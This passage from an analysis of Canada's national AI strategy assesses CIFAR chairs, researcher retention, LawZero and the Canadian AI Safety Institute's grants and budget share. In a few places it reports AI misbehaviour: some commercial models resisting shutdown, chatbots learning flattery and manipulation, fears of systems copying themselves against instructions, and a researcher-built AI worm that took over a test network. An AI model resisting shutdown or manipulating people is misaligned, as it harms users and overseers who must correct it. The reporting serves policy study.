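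The omission was understandable in 2021, when officials designed the phase, well before chatbots led cabinet ministers to discuss AI risk. It became harder to defend later. CIFAR updated its one-page summary, *The Impact of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2024), in the month the safety institute opened. The summary gives a dozen figures on jobs, start-ups, investment, migration and papers, but none on safety.

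### How much the 42% can bear

The best available figure on additionality is the 42% of responding chairs who said their research would not otherwise have happened. ISED publishes only the percentage, which equals 30 people if all 72 respondents answered the question.

With only 72 respondents, chance could shift the figure considerably. If they were a random sample from a large population, the 95% confidence interval would be about 31% to 53% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). But there are only 120 chairs, and the survey reached 60% of them, so if the replies were random, the interval would narrow to about 34% to 49%.

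The replies weren't random, however. Chairs decided for themselves whether to answer, and the ones who felt they owed most to CIFAR may have been keener to say so. The safest approach is to assume nothing at all about the 48 who stayed silent:

- if none of them would have agreed, the true figure is 30 out of 120, or 25%
- if all of them would have agreed, it is 78 out of 120, or 65%

The survey alone doesn't rule out that the money was decisive for only a quarter of the chairs, or for nearly two-thirds, though both extremes are unlikely. The same calculation for the 65% who reported an influence on their direction gives a range of 39% to 79%.

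A larger survey would fix that, but the question would still be flawed. A chair holder with a council grant for drug discovery might use her CIFAR money to hire two students to work on robot navigation. She could truthfully answer that the navigation research would not have occurred without the chair. Without it, she might have found another grant for the same students, put them on drug discovery, or published less. Each of these implies a different effect on Canadian science, but her answer is the same in all three cases. Most of the chairs in the earlier survey also had council grants, so this situation must be common.

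The chairs also had a reason to answer favourably, because the evaluation helps the government decide whether to renew the programme. 84% of them called the strategy extremely important. Companies funded through the innovation clusters answered much as the professors did, with 38% saying they would not have gone ahead without the money. Both groups may be right, or about two in five people may say this whenever they are asked whether their funding mattered. However, the figure was only 24% among members of CIFAR's older programmes.

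Interviews couldn't correct for this, since all 38 interviewees run the programme, advise it or receive its money. ISED named such bias as a limitation in 2022, but its second evaluation named only two others. Some projects were too new to judge, and other federal AI programmes made it hard to tell which results came from this one. To address the second limitation, the evaluators asked "various ecosystem stakeholders" more questions about the strategy's specific impact, but that phrase seems to mean the same sort of people as the interviewees.

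Neither evaluation had a comparison group, and there seems to be no independent study that estimates the strategy's effects. CIFAR commissioned the often-cited Accenture report. CIFAR's own impact reports give national totals, such as 140,000 AI professionals in Canada, but don't estimate how many there would have been without the strategy.

A better study looks feasible. CIFAR appointed the chairs in waves, with 43 in place in 2018–19, 80 a year later and 105 the year after that. A researcher could compare papers by people in the first wave with papers by those in the third, for the years when only the first group had funding. Text-matching of the kind Myers used would show whether the early group moved closer to safety research or any other topic. The institutes may have nominated their most promising people first, which would bias the comparison. Someone still waiting for a chair at Mila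 could also pick up ideas from a colleague who already had one, which would make the chairs look less influential than they were. Even with these flaws, the study would be a big improvement on asking people to judge their own grants.

### What defenders of the strategy reply

The best-known public argument about the first phase was over who benefited from it, and had little to do with safety or methods. Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, interviewed critics who thought Canada was training people and producing ideas for foreign companies. Louis Têtu, who runs a software firm in Quebec City, complained that a leading McGill professor was on Facebook's payroll. The strategy's defenders mostly responded to that criticism, but some of what they said also applies to the evaluations.

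One reply is that results take time. Foteini Agrafioti, who led the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research, pointed out that a graduate student needs four or five years to finish. The same delay applies to research agendas. A student who switched to alignment in 2023 might finish a doctorate in 2027 or 2028, so an evaluation that stops in March 2025 would miss most of the results. But nobody collected data on thesis topics, which would have shown such a switch long before the thesis was finished.

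Another argument is that researchers should choose their own problems. Garth Gibson, then head of the Vector Institute, told Hemmadi that the institute brings in academics to do their own research and doesn't tell them to make a company successful. On this view, a ministry that set a safety target in 2021 would probably have chosen the wrong one, and flexible money left people free to respond when the risks became clearer. The remark about quick pivots and the turn to COVID-19 both fit this argument. But without a count, nobody can tell how many chairs used their freedom to take up safety.

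Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer at Amii, dislikes government "meddling in things" on principle, but he volunteered that the strategy had been good value. By his account, the University of Alberta had gone from about ten core AI faculty members to 35 in five years. "It doesn't change the research problems—they're just as hard", he said, but it made the work more exciting and there was more of it. Sutton was talking about the difficulty of the problems, so his remark doesn't show whether the strategy changed which topics researchers chose. Still, most of the evaluation data would also lead one to expect more people working on hard problems they already cared about.

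A control group is hard to find when a programme covers so many of a country's leading researchers, and the chairs know more about their own alternatives than any economist does. Both are reasons to treat the 42% as a rough clue, though not as a measurement.

The strongest reply may be that the strategy never had a safety goal. It set out to attract researchers and spread the use of AI, and ISED judged it on those terms. That argument is getting weaker, because under the new national strategy announced in June 2026, Canadians are supposed to be able to use AI "safely and with confidence" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Whether evaluators can check this will depend on whether the next logic model includes a safety outcome. The one scheduled evaluation that will have to address safety is that of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but ISED doesn't plan to carry it out until 2029–30, around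 the time the institute's first five-year budget runs out.

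## Whether Canada kept its researchers, and what drew some of them to safety

In early 2017, university and technology leaders who feared losing AI researchers to the United States lobbied the Canadian government for money to train and keep them, as Hemmadi (2024) recounts in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*. The government responded with the national strategy, so the strategy should pass the talent test more easily than the other two. Keeping researchers also matters for safety, because a government can't steer the work of researchers who have left the country.

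### Counting chairs

The number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 129 in 2023–24, according to ISED. The target for March 2026 was 135. The number then seems to have slipped to 126 by July 2025, when CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to the government that there were 126 chairs at 17 universities, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026). By June 2026 there were 143, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Much of that increase probably came from the round of appointments and renewals in May 2026.

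These totals show how many people CIFAR funds. A professor who has worked in Toronto for ten years adds one to the count when she receives a chair, and so does someone who moves there from Zurich. ISED's count doesn't separate the two, so it could rise with the budget even if nobody had moved or thought of moving.

The chairs' students matter at least as much, since there are more of them and they are freer to leave. ISED counted 310 graduates under the chairs' supervision in 2023–24, up from 254 the year before and nearly double the target of 160. It does not report where they went to work, and graduates count toward the target whether or not they stay in Canada.

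### Looking at jobs abroad

ISED's main evidence on retention comes from its survey of chair holders. Of those who replied, 40% had considered a similar position abroad, and another 21% had considered positions both abroad and elsewhere in Canada. ISED cites the combined 61% as evidence that the programme helped attract and keep researchers. A further 10% had looked only within Canada, and 19% had considered only the CIFAR post.

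The 61% figure, which represents 44 people if all 72 respondents answered the question, does not show that the programme kept anyone. ISED's question does not distinguish between someone who turned down a written offer at twice the salary because of the chair and someone who read a job advertisement but stayed because their children liked their school.

The survey also went only to people who still held chairs. If ten chair holders had left for American companies the year before, their departure would not have changed the 61%.

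The figure does show that many chair holders were open to moving. The programme could only have retained people who might otherwise have left, so the 61% is better read as a rough ceiling on its effect than as an estimate. ISED could have estimated the effect much more accurately by asking chair holders whether they had received a firm offer, what it was worth and what settled their decision.

### From 10% to 3%

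Canada looks much worse in an international comparison. In 2019 it had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers, second only to the United States. By 2022 its share had fallen to 3%, which put it in sixth place. The figures come from a talent tracker by MacroPolo, a branch of the Paulson Institute think tank in Chicago. ISED cites them in its own evaluation of the strategy.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* follows researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It treats them as roughly the top 20% of the field, since the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022. The "most elite" group, about the top 2%, consists of authors whose papers the organisers chose for a talk. The tracker records where each author studied and now works, and treats the country of their first degree as their country of origin. Geoffrey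 Hinton, who took his first degree at Cambridge, would count as British by origin although he made his career in Toronto.

Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the data is mainly about China. China's share of the elite group rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 12% in 2022, though changes in how many Chinese researchers took part in NeurIPS may explain some of the increase. Strome also said the results meant that Canada could not let up in recruiting and keeping talent.

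Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how far China's rise can explain the change. If China goes from zero to 12% and everyone else keeps their relative positions, every other country's share shrinks by 12%:

- the United States would fall from 65% to 57.2%, and its actual share in 2022 was 57%
- Canada would fall from 10% to 8.8%, and its actual share was 3%

So China's rise accounts for almost all of the American decline but only about one of the seven points that Canada lost. CIFAR's reply is correct, but it leaves most of Canada's decline unexplained.

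Departures could explain the drop in Canada's share from 10% to 3%, but so could the way MacroPolo counts. ISED describes the elite group as the top 0.5% of researchers, while MacroPolo's update puts it at about 2%. If both figures are right, and NeurIPS gave talks to a larger share of authors in 2022, the elite groups in the two years aren't comparable. Judging by the conference's acceptance rates, submissions also grew by more than half over the period, so the elite group would have grown about sixfold. Three percent of the larger group would then be nearly twice as many people as 10% of the smaller one. This would fit ISED's view that Canada kept adding researchers but other countries added them faster.

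How MacroPolo assigns researchers to countries could matter too. For its figures on American institutions, *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) counts everyone who works for an organisation headquartered in the United States, including graduate students. For some other figures, it uses the country where the researcher lives. If the elite ranking uses headquarters, a McGill professor who takes a job at Google's Montreal office is no longer counted in Canada's total, even though they still live in Montreal.

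The tracker's most direct measure of retention is the share of top researchers who did their graduate studies in Canada and are still there. In 2019, half were still in Canada and a quarter were in the United States. In 2022, Hemmadi reports, 37.5% were in Canada and 43.8% were in the United States. The change is worrying, but the percentages suggest a tiny sample, since they match six and seven people out of 16 (or 12 and 14 out of 32). If the sample was 16, two more people staying in Canada would have brought the share back to half.

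### Little news since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026. Mila and the consulting firm Bain put Canada's share of the world's top AI researchers at 10% again in January 2026, as Patriquin (2026) reports in *Despite vast research talent, Canada underperforms in commercial AI*. This can be read as a recovery from 3% only if both counts covered the same kind of people in the same way. Mila also had an interest in showing strong research and weak business results, since the report's co-author ran its venture arm and wanted a fund to turn Canadian research into Canadian companies.

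Other recent figures cover much broader groups and are mixed. Most Canadian science and engineering graduates stay in the country long term, according to a Statistics Canada study described in *Canada isn't losing as many STEM grads as you think* (Hemmadi, 2025), though the brightest young technology graduates may still be leaving. Better Dwelling's *Canada Is Attracting Less Elite Talent* reports that 22% of foreign postdoctoral researchers who arrived between 2010 and 2014 became permanent residents within ten years, down from 28% of those who arrived between 2000 and 2004. Both groups include researchers in every field and arrived before the AI strategy existed.

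A report by the Conference Board of Canada and the Institute for Canadian Citizenship covers AI more directly. It found that immigrants who work in software, AI and cybersecurity leave Canada at above-average rates (Osman, 2025, *Highly educated and skilled immigrants are twice as likely to leave Canada*). This is consistent with Canada losing AI talent, but the group includes many people who build ordinary software as well as researchers.

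Overall, the evidence on whether the strategy kept researchers in Canada is weak. The chairs very likely kept some people, because money and good colleagues are common reasons for staying anywhere, but nobody has a decent estimate of how many.

### Asking for C$434 million

The institutes told the government that people were leaving. In July 2025 they and CIFAR asked for C$434 million, which Hemmadi (2026) breaks down in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. The request included C$186 million for the chairs, C$108 million for commercialisation programmes, C$75 million for a venture fund for companies led by scientists, and C$65 million for administration, with no item for safety research.

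They warned that Canada would have no way to recruit more AI talent after March 2026, and that academics start looking for jobs up to a year ahead. They cited professors who had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. These departures are the most concrete evidence of loss in the debate. Two of the three destinations are universities, though, so company pay can't be the only attraction.

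The institutes had an obvious interest in warning of a gap, and the gap was short, if there was one at all. The government left their request out of its November 2025 budget, but CIFAR was appointing and renewing chairs again by May 2026. The new national strategy of June 2026 promised to expand the programme from 143 chairs to nearly 200. It also included C$130 million for commercialisation, which is more than the institutes had asked for, though the two sums may cover different periods.

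At the average award in the May round, 57 more chairs would cost around C$6.5 million a year, which is cheap for a national programme. University Affairs mentions international recruitment as part of the expansion but does not mention reserving a share of the chairs for safety.

### Bengio changes direction

The most famous Canadian researcher to take up safety, Mila founder Yoshua Bengio, did so without any safety programme. He had spent decades helping to make learning systems more capable before he tried ChatGPT in early 2023. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, writes that its command of language impressed Bengio, but the direction of progress alarmed him more. He feared that people would misuse much stronger systems, or that the systems would turn against their makers.

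Bengio began with public warnings, as lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The companies did not pause. He later chaired an international report on AI safety. In the spring of 2024 he started work on a technical answer, and in June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero's stated aims covered both kinds of safety. McIntyre (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*, lists algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and loss of human control among the risks it aims to address.

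LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Commercial chatbots learn largely by imitating what people write, and critics think they pick up flattery and manipulation in the process. Some commercial models have also resisted being shut down. Bengio's team wants a model that learns which statements are true and explains what it observes, but has no goals of its own. In the short term, LawZero would attach it to other companies' AI agents as a guardrail. Scientist AI would judge whether an agent's proposed action was likely to cause harm, and harmful actions could be blocked. LawZero may eventually build a complete alternative to today's chatbots, but its managers told Patriquin that they had not settled on a product.

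LawZero had raised US$30 million from donors by its launch and more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The grant, announced in August 2025, is for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025).

Large public funding came later. In February 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to back LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). That same month, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). In September, the two countries committed C$300 million to LawZero (BetaKit, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero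 receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" that amount, so the final sum could be smaller, and it is unclear how much Canada will pay. Still, the maximum is more than twice the cost of the first phase of the national strategy.

The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computers in Canada, which LawZero will obtain through two Canadian data centre companies. Solomon presented the investment as a way to build Canada's sovereign AI capacity as well as to make AI safer. These aims are compatible for now, but they could conflict if the best partner for a safety project were an American company, or if computers were cheaper abroad.

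LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, but two governments are now set to become its largest funders by a wide margin.

### Between universities and companies

Other researchers with Canadian careers came to safety through companies. Hinton worked for Google for about a decade while keeping his ties to Toronto. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His former student Ilya Sutskever went from the University of Toronto to Google and then co-founded OpenAI, an American company. In 2023 Sutskever helped start a team there to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another company outside Canada, Safe Superintelligence.

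David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor and Canada CIFAR AI Chair, took leave to lead a team that tested models for signs of misalignment at Anthropic, an American developer of frontier models. He later returned to Toronto. His leave was a loss on the talent test, since Canada had paid to keep him, but it may well have been a gain for safety because he could work with frontier models at Anthropic and bring what he learned back to his students.

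For ministers, keeping talent and supporting safety can conflict. If they counted everyone who leaves the country as a failure, they would discourage moves that give academics access to the models they want to study.

Movement in the other direction is also common, and not only among safety researchers. *Canada's Deteriorating AI Position* (2025), a study of patents, notes that the chief scientists of both Mila and the Vector Institute had worked for Google, and treats this as a threat to Canadian control of research results. It finds that the number of AI patents invented in Canada grew by about 40% between 2018 and 2023, while the number owned there grew by only 20%. For safety, foreign ownership of a patent matters less than a contract that stops a researcher from publishing bad news about a model.

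The pull of American companies is unlikely to weaken soon. In 2025, private investment in AI was US$286 billion in the United States and US$4.3 billion in Canada, according to *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026). Sean Mullin, a former adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, told Forster that almost every other Western country loses talent to Silicon Valley.

### Conviction, donors, companies and the state

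Personal conviction seems to explain best why the well-known researchers changed direction. Bengio and Hinton both went public with their fears in the first half of 2023, when Bengio worked at a university and Hinton at Google. They had different employers and funders, but they had watched the same jump in what language models could do. The institutes' 2025 letter lists Richard Sutton alongside them among the researchers in the chairs programme, yet Sutton has argued publicly that fears of AI are overblown. If the funding had been what moved people toward safety, it would probably have moved him at least a little.

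Three famous men are a small and unrepresentative sample. All of them had secure positions and could change subject without worrying about their next grant. A doctoral student who shares their concerns still needs a supervisor who works on safety, a stipend and some prospect of a job, so money from any source could matter much more to students than it did to Bengio.

Donors enabled a worried professor to start a laboratory. They committed US$30 million before LawZero had shown that its approach worked, and governments followed more than a year later. A ministry would have found it hard to commit money that early, since it normally needs a programme, a call for proposals and some evidence that the recipient can deliver. Companies offered researchers good pay and access to the newest models. They also provided some of the motivation for safety work by releasing the products that alarmed people.

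Most of the state's contribution came earlier, through years of public funding that helped gather the students and colleagues from whom Bengio could recruit. BetaKit reports that Mila incubated LawZero and that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to the institute. LawZero's staff work on the second floor of Mila's building, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, sits on LawZero's board. Given his reputation, Bengio might have built LawZero without those students and colleagues, but probably more slowly and perhaps in another country. This is a real benefit of general research funding, although nobody in 2017 could have planned it and it depended on Bengio changing his mind.

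LawZero already exists, so the public money for it will have to achieve something different. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later. If most of the new staff come from robotics, medical imaging or ordinary software jobs, the two governments will have paid for a lot of additional safety research. But if LawZero hires them from Mila's other safety projects or from companies' safety teams, much of the money will pay people to do work similar to what they did before.

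## The Canadian AI Safety Institute and its share of public AI money

About two years before backing LawZero, the Canadian government set aside C$50 million for its own safety institute. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, is the country's clearest attempt to steer researchers toward safety, because it gives them money earmarked for it. It is hard to tell whether the institute has changed anyone's research, partly because its first grants went to people CIFAR was already paying.

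### One office and two research streams

An office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) oversees the institute's research agenda and deals with foreign counterparts, while other bodies run its two research streams. CIFAR received C$27 million of the C$50 million to fund questions that researchers propose, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). The remaining C$23 million, or about C$4.6 million a year, has to cover the office and the government-directed projects at the National Research Council. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 of those projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister on questions in Parliament.

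The institute has no power to regulate. Its mandate includes model testing, but when it opened, a senior official told The Logic that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access to systems before their release. The institute was slow to publish guidance. It worked with Australia on a research agenda about AI-generated content, published in July 2025. Its first blog post, on what model testers should disclose about their results, followed in July 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*).

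### How CIFAR picks projects

Two Canada CIFAR AI Chairs direct the CIFAR programme: Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Catherine Régis, a health law professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila. A research council of nine other people advises them. Its members come from CIFAR, the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). The advisers therefore come largely from the same institutes as the applicants. That's hard to avoid in a small field, but it may not reassure safety researchers outside those institutes.

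Besides the short Catalyst Grants, the programme funds Solution Networks, larger teams that each receive up to C$700,000 and spend two or three years building something people can use.

CIFAR moves quickly for a public funder. The first Catalyst competition closed in late February 2025, and CIFAR announced ten winners in early June. Each received C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. Paying two would leave little or no money for anything else.

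For its next Catalyst competition, CIFAR published the scoring system in CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025). Members of the research council and outside experts gave marks as follows:

- 35% for potential impact on society
- 25% for originality and significance
- 15% for the applicants' research record
- 15% for feasibility, including the team's expertise
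- 10% for mixing disciplines

These criteria do not reward researchers for moving into safety from another subject, and the marks for record and expertise probably favour people already close to the topic. However, CIFAR required the lead applicant to come from the social sciences or humanities, which excluded most of the usual candidates. It also offered to find these applicants partners in computer science.

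CIFAR asked for work on the risks of frontier models. Its suggested questions ranged from international oversight of AI to public literacy, and it welcomed ideas outside the list. A researcher could win funding without working on the hardest part of the subject, as with the American call that mentioned Zika among many other viruses.

Winners could get C$70,000 a year for up to two years and spend at most 20% of it, or C$14,000 a year, on computing. That would pay for experiments on small models but not much more. Lowey quotes Papernot saying that even the C$2 billion the government had promised for computing "is really just keeping us afloat".

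### The twelve projects of 2025

By the end of 2025, CIFAR had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten Catalyst Grants account for C$1 million, and two Solution Networks for C$1.4 million. The table sorts the projects by the kind of risk they mainly address, based on descriptions in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) and *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025).

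| Main risk | Project | Leaders | C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms already happening | Detecting foreign influence campaigns | Taylor, McQuinn | 100,000 |
| | Protecting the databases behind search engines and chatbots from planted falsehoods | Bagheri, Tang, Fung | 100,000 |
| | Stopping image generators from producing explicit pictures or leaking private data | Park | 100,000 |
| | Spotting fake evidence and unreliable AI-written documents in court | Bagheri, Grossman | 700,000 |
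| | Reducing bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin English | Seyyed-Kalantari, Ogbuokiri | 700,000 |
| Failures of systems now coming into use | Finding language models' weaknesses automatically | Gidel | 100,000 |
| | Safeguards for chemistry laboratories that run themselves | Aspuru-Guzik | 100,000 |
| | Testing AI for robots, coding and driving | Khomh, Ma, Goebel | 100,000 |
| | Keeping programmers in control of AI coding tools | Cheung, Guo | 100,000 |
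| | Giving AI agents rules that people can read | McIlraith | 100,000 |
| Control and alignment of more advanced AI | Training AI to explain the hidden reasons behind statements | Bengio | 100,000 |
| | Using debate to improve how AI agents reason about human norms | Hadfield | 100,000 |

About 71% of the money went to research on existing harms, 21% to work on failures of systems now coming into use, and 8% to work on controlling more advanced AI. The two networks largely determine these shares, since together they received more than all ten Catalyst Grants. The sorting is also debatable, because the projects on language-model weaknesses, coding tools and rules for agents could all help with more advanced systems. Counting those three as control research would raise its share to 21%.

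CIFAR may pay less than the full C$2.4 million, because the International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in poorer countries, is sharing the cost of the Pidgin English network. The C$1.4 million for the networks covers two years, so CIFAR had spent less than C$2.4 million by the end of 2025.

### Why known risks came first

The pattern follows from an early decision. In a February 2025 webinar, Papernot and Régis said the programme would concentrate at first on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, and put less weight on the longer-term possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, to save money and keep the programme focused on safety.

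There is a good case for this order. People are already losing money to voice-cloning scams, and a researcher can measure whether a detector catches them. Academics can do much of this work on small models, without a developer's permission. The co-directors also argued that people won't adopt AI unless they think it is safe, and governments keen on adoption are more likely to keep paying for research that seems to encourage it. The budget was another constraint. Lowey reports that Amazon expected to spend about US$25 billion per quarter on capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI, which is equivalent to spending the programme's whole C$27 million about every two hours.

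The case against starts with the severity of the neglected risks. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio urged a parliamentary committee to pass a law covering systems that could help people design weapons and dangerous cyberattacks, or that could copy themselves against instructions, according to infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. He was asking for regulation, but the same concern applies to grants. If such systems might be built within a few years, research on controlling them has to start before they arrive.

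Another argument against the early focus is that some of the work might happen without public money. Banks have a reason to pay for fraud detection, and courts have a reason to want a tool that flags forged evidence. Far fewer organisations have a direct reason to pay for research on keeping future systems under human control, so public money spent there is more likely to support work that would not otherwise happen. The Pidgin English project is a partial exception because AI companies have apparently done little about the problem, even though more than 140 million people speak the language.

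Some of the disagreement depends on how well research carries over from one risk to another. A better way to find weaknesses in a language model's safeguards could help prevent people from using the model to write phishing emails or to make pathogens. A test for bias against one dialect would help speakers of that dialect but would teach researchers little about an AI agent that evades oversight.

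The gap between present and future risks has also narrowed since the webinar. In June 2026, University of Toronto and Vector Institute researchers published an experimental computer worm that runs on a freely available AI model. It studies each target, writes an attack for it and copies itself. *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy* (Manjengwa, 2026) reports that the worm took over nearly three-quarters of a test network in a week. The researchers built the worm to spread, so the model did not escape on its own initiative, but the worm was close to one of the threats Bengio had described to Parliament two years earlier.

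CIFAR has since widened the programme. In February 2026 it added four alignment projects at C$165,000 each, as part of Canada's C$1 million contribution to a British-led scheme (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One is on estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, and another is on whether corrective training can be trusted as a safeguard. In March, CIFAR announced eight more projects from the social science competition, worth over C$1 million in total (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). This brought the programme to 24 projects and a little over C$4 million, about a fifth of it for the control and alignment of advanced AI.

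The share for advanced AI rose from 8% to roughly 20% in a few months, largely because CIFAR joined a scheme that funds only alignment research. A narrow earmark can evidently change a small programme's priorities quickly, but this doesn't show that the researchers changed their own priorities.

The grants also added up to only about 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million when the institute was more than a quarter of the way through its five years. CIFAR has other costs and planned more awards. It invited proposals for up to three further networks by April 2026, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). Still, a shortage of money can't be the only reason the programme has stayed small.

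### Who was already working on safety

All ten of the safety programme's first Catalyst Grants went to teams that included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. These chairs already had flexible money from CIFAR that they could have spent on safety.

At least three of the leaders had worked on safety before. Bengio had started his technical safety research in 2024, and his nonprofit, LawZero, launched with US$30 million in the same month that CIFAR gave him C$100,000. His grant was for a guardrail that monitors AI agents, which LawZero also planned to build in the short term. He would very probably have pursued the idea without the grant. CIFAR had profiled Foutse Khomh and Sheila McIlraith in 2023 for their research on trustworthy and safe AI.

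The programme's overlap with existing research was public from the institute's launch, when Brooks reported that it would further work Canadian experts had already started, including on disinformation and privacy. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, said that many Mila researchers were already working on these issues. Funding experienced people is a sensible way for a new programme to get results, even though it lowers additionality.

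The March 2026 round drew on a wider range of researchers. Only two of its eight teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and the others brought in economists, political scientists and a group working on Indigenous data governance. Many of them may be new to AI safety, but most didn't have to change their research much. For example, a political scientist who studies persuasion can study persuasion by chatbots. This is consistent with Myers's finding that researchers mostly answer calls that are close to their past work.

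Some of the apparent shift toward safety may also be a change in how projects are described. One of the March projects, led by Michael Inzlicht at the University of Toronto, examines whether chatbots' apparent empathy leads patients to trust them too much. CIFAR describes this as a risk of "deceptive alignment", a term alignment researchers normally use for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals so that they won't correct it. The medical question deserves study, but anyone who counted projects by searching for the term would misclassify this one.

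Funding postdocs may be the best way to produce safety research that would not have happened otherwise. Ten Catalyst Grants could support up to 20 postdocs, and a postdoc choosing a first independent topic has much less to give up than a professor with a full laboratory. CIFAR could learn a lot by checking what these postdocs worked on before their fellowships and what they do five years later.

Amii offers the clearest sign of a change inside an institute. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) reports that after the safety institute opened, Amii built a five-person safety team, with two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoc, and planned research on the weaknesses of frontier models. Lefaivre Škopac runs the team, so she has a reason to present it well. But new posts are stronger evidence of change than projects, because existing projects are easier to relabel as safety work.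 The evidence would be weaker if Amii moved the staff over from similar work.

Less information is available about results. Davidson's review of 2025 mentions more than 55 experts and a tool against disinformation that was still in development. It also describes a Mila project on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots and a Vector Institute study that compared the reliability of 11 leading models. Neither is among the 12 projects, so the programme's work goes somewhat beyond its grant list. The organisation that runs the programme published this review, which describes activities rather than results, when most of the projects were less than a year old.

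### What a count of papers could show

A more direct test of agenda change would be to measure the share of Canadian AI papers that are about safety. An analyst could collect all AI papers with at least one author at a Canadian institution, use the abstracts to identify safety research, and track its share starting several years before 2024. The share matters more than the number because the total number of AI papers has also been growing. The figures that the Government of Canada published at the launch rank Canada first in the G7 for AI papers per person since 2019, but they don't separate safety research from the rest of the field.

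The analyst would need at least two definitions of safety. A broad one would include misinformation, privacy and bias, while a narrow one would cover only alignment, control and dangerous abilities. If the share that met the broad definition rose while the share that met the narrow one stayed flat, this would suggest the programme had mostly expanded work on present harms, or that researchers had started using the programme's language.

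The first grants began in mid-2025 and ran for a year. Researchers then need time for writing and peer review, so the first papers that owe much to the grants should appear mostly in 2026 and 2027. The projects from March 2026 can run until 2028. A jump in Canadian safety papers in 2025 would therefore be almost no evidence of the institute's influence, and would more likely reflect the alarm that followed ChatGPT.

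Even a perfect count might miss the institute's effect because the programme is so small. Suppose each of the first ten grants leads to three papers that nobody would otherwise have written. That would add 30 papers, while the Vector Institute alone reports 451 in a year. A large rise in the national share would have to come mostly from other causes, unless the grants had also persuaded many unfunded researchers to take up safety work.

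A more sensitive test would compare CIFAR's winners with rejected applicants and with researchers who never applied, as in the Swedish study. CIFAR will already have some of the data, because it requires the social science winners to report after the first year and at the end.

### Two percent of two different totals

The institute's initial C$50 million was about 2.1% of the C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 budget. In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to expand it, as part of a new national strategy, "AI for All". That is about 2.2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*).

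The rise from 2.1% to 2.2% means nothing. ISED doesn't print a total in the strategy, but the new commitments with a price attached come to about C$2.36 billion:

| Commitment in June 2026 | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Affordable computing for smaller companies | 700 |
| Regional programme for AI adoption and commercialisation | 500 |
| Fund for growing technology companies | 500 |
| AI projects to improve health | 200 |
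| Two health data platforms | 200 |
| Commercialisation at the three national institutes | 130 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Support for creators who use AI | 50 |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | 30 |

The institute's share of this total is again 2.1%. The list also leaves out promises with no stated cost, including a public supercomputer and about 70 more research chairs. If these promises bring new spending, the real share is lower.

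The two totals also cover different things. About C$2 billion of the 2024 package was for computing, and the institute's C$50 million was about 12.5% of the rest. In 2026, C$700 million was for computing, and the institute's share of the rest was about 3%. By this measure, safety's share fell sharply, mostly because the government added large sums for adoption, health and growing companies. The periods may also differ. The 2024 money covers five years, while ISED gives no period for the new C$50 million. The C$500 million growth fund can buy shares in companies, so the government may recover some of that money.

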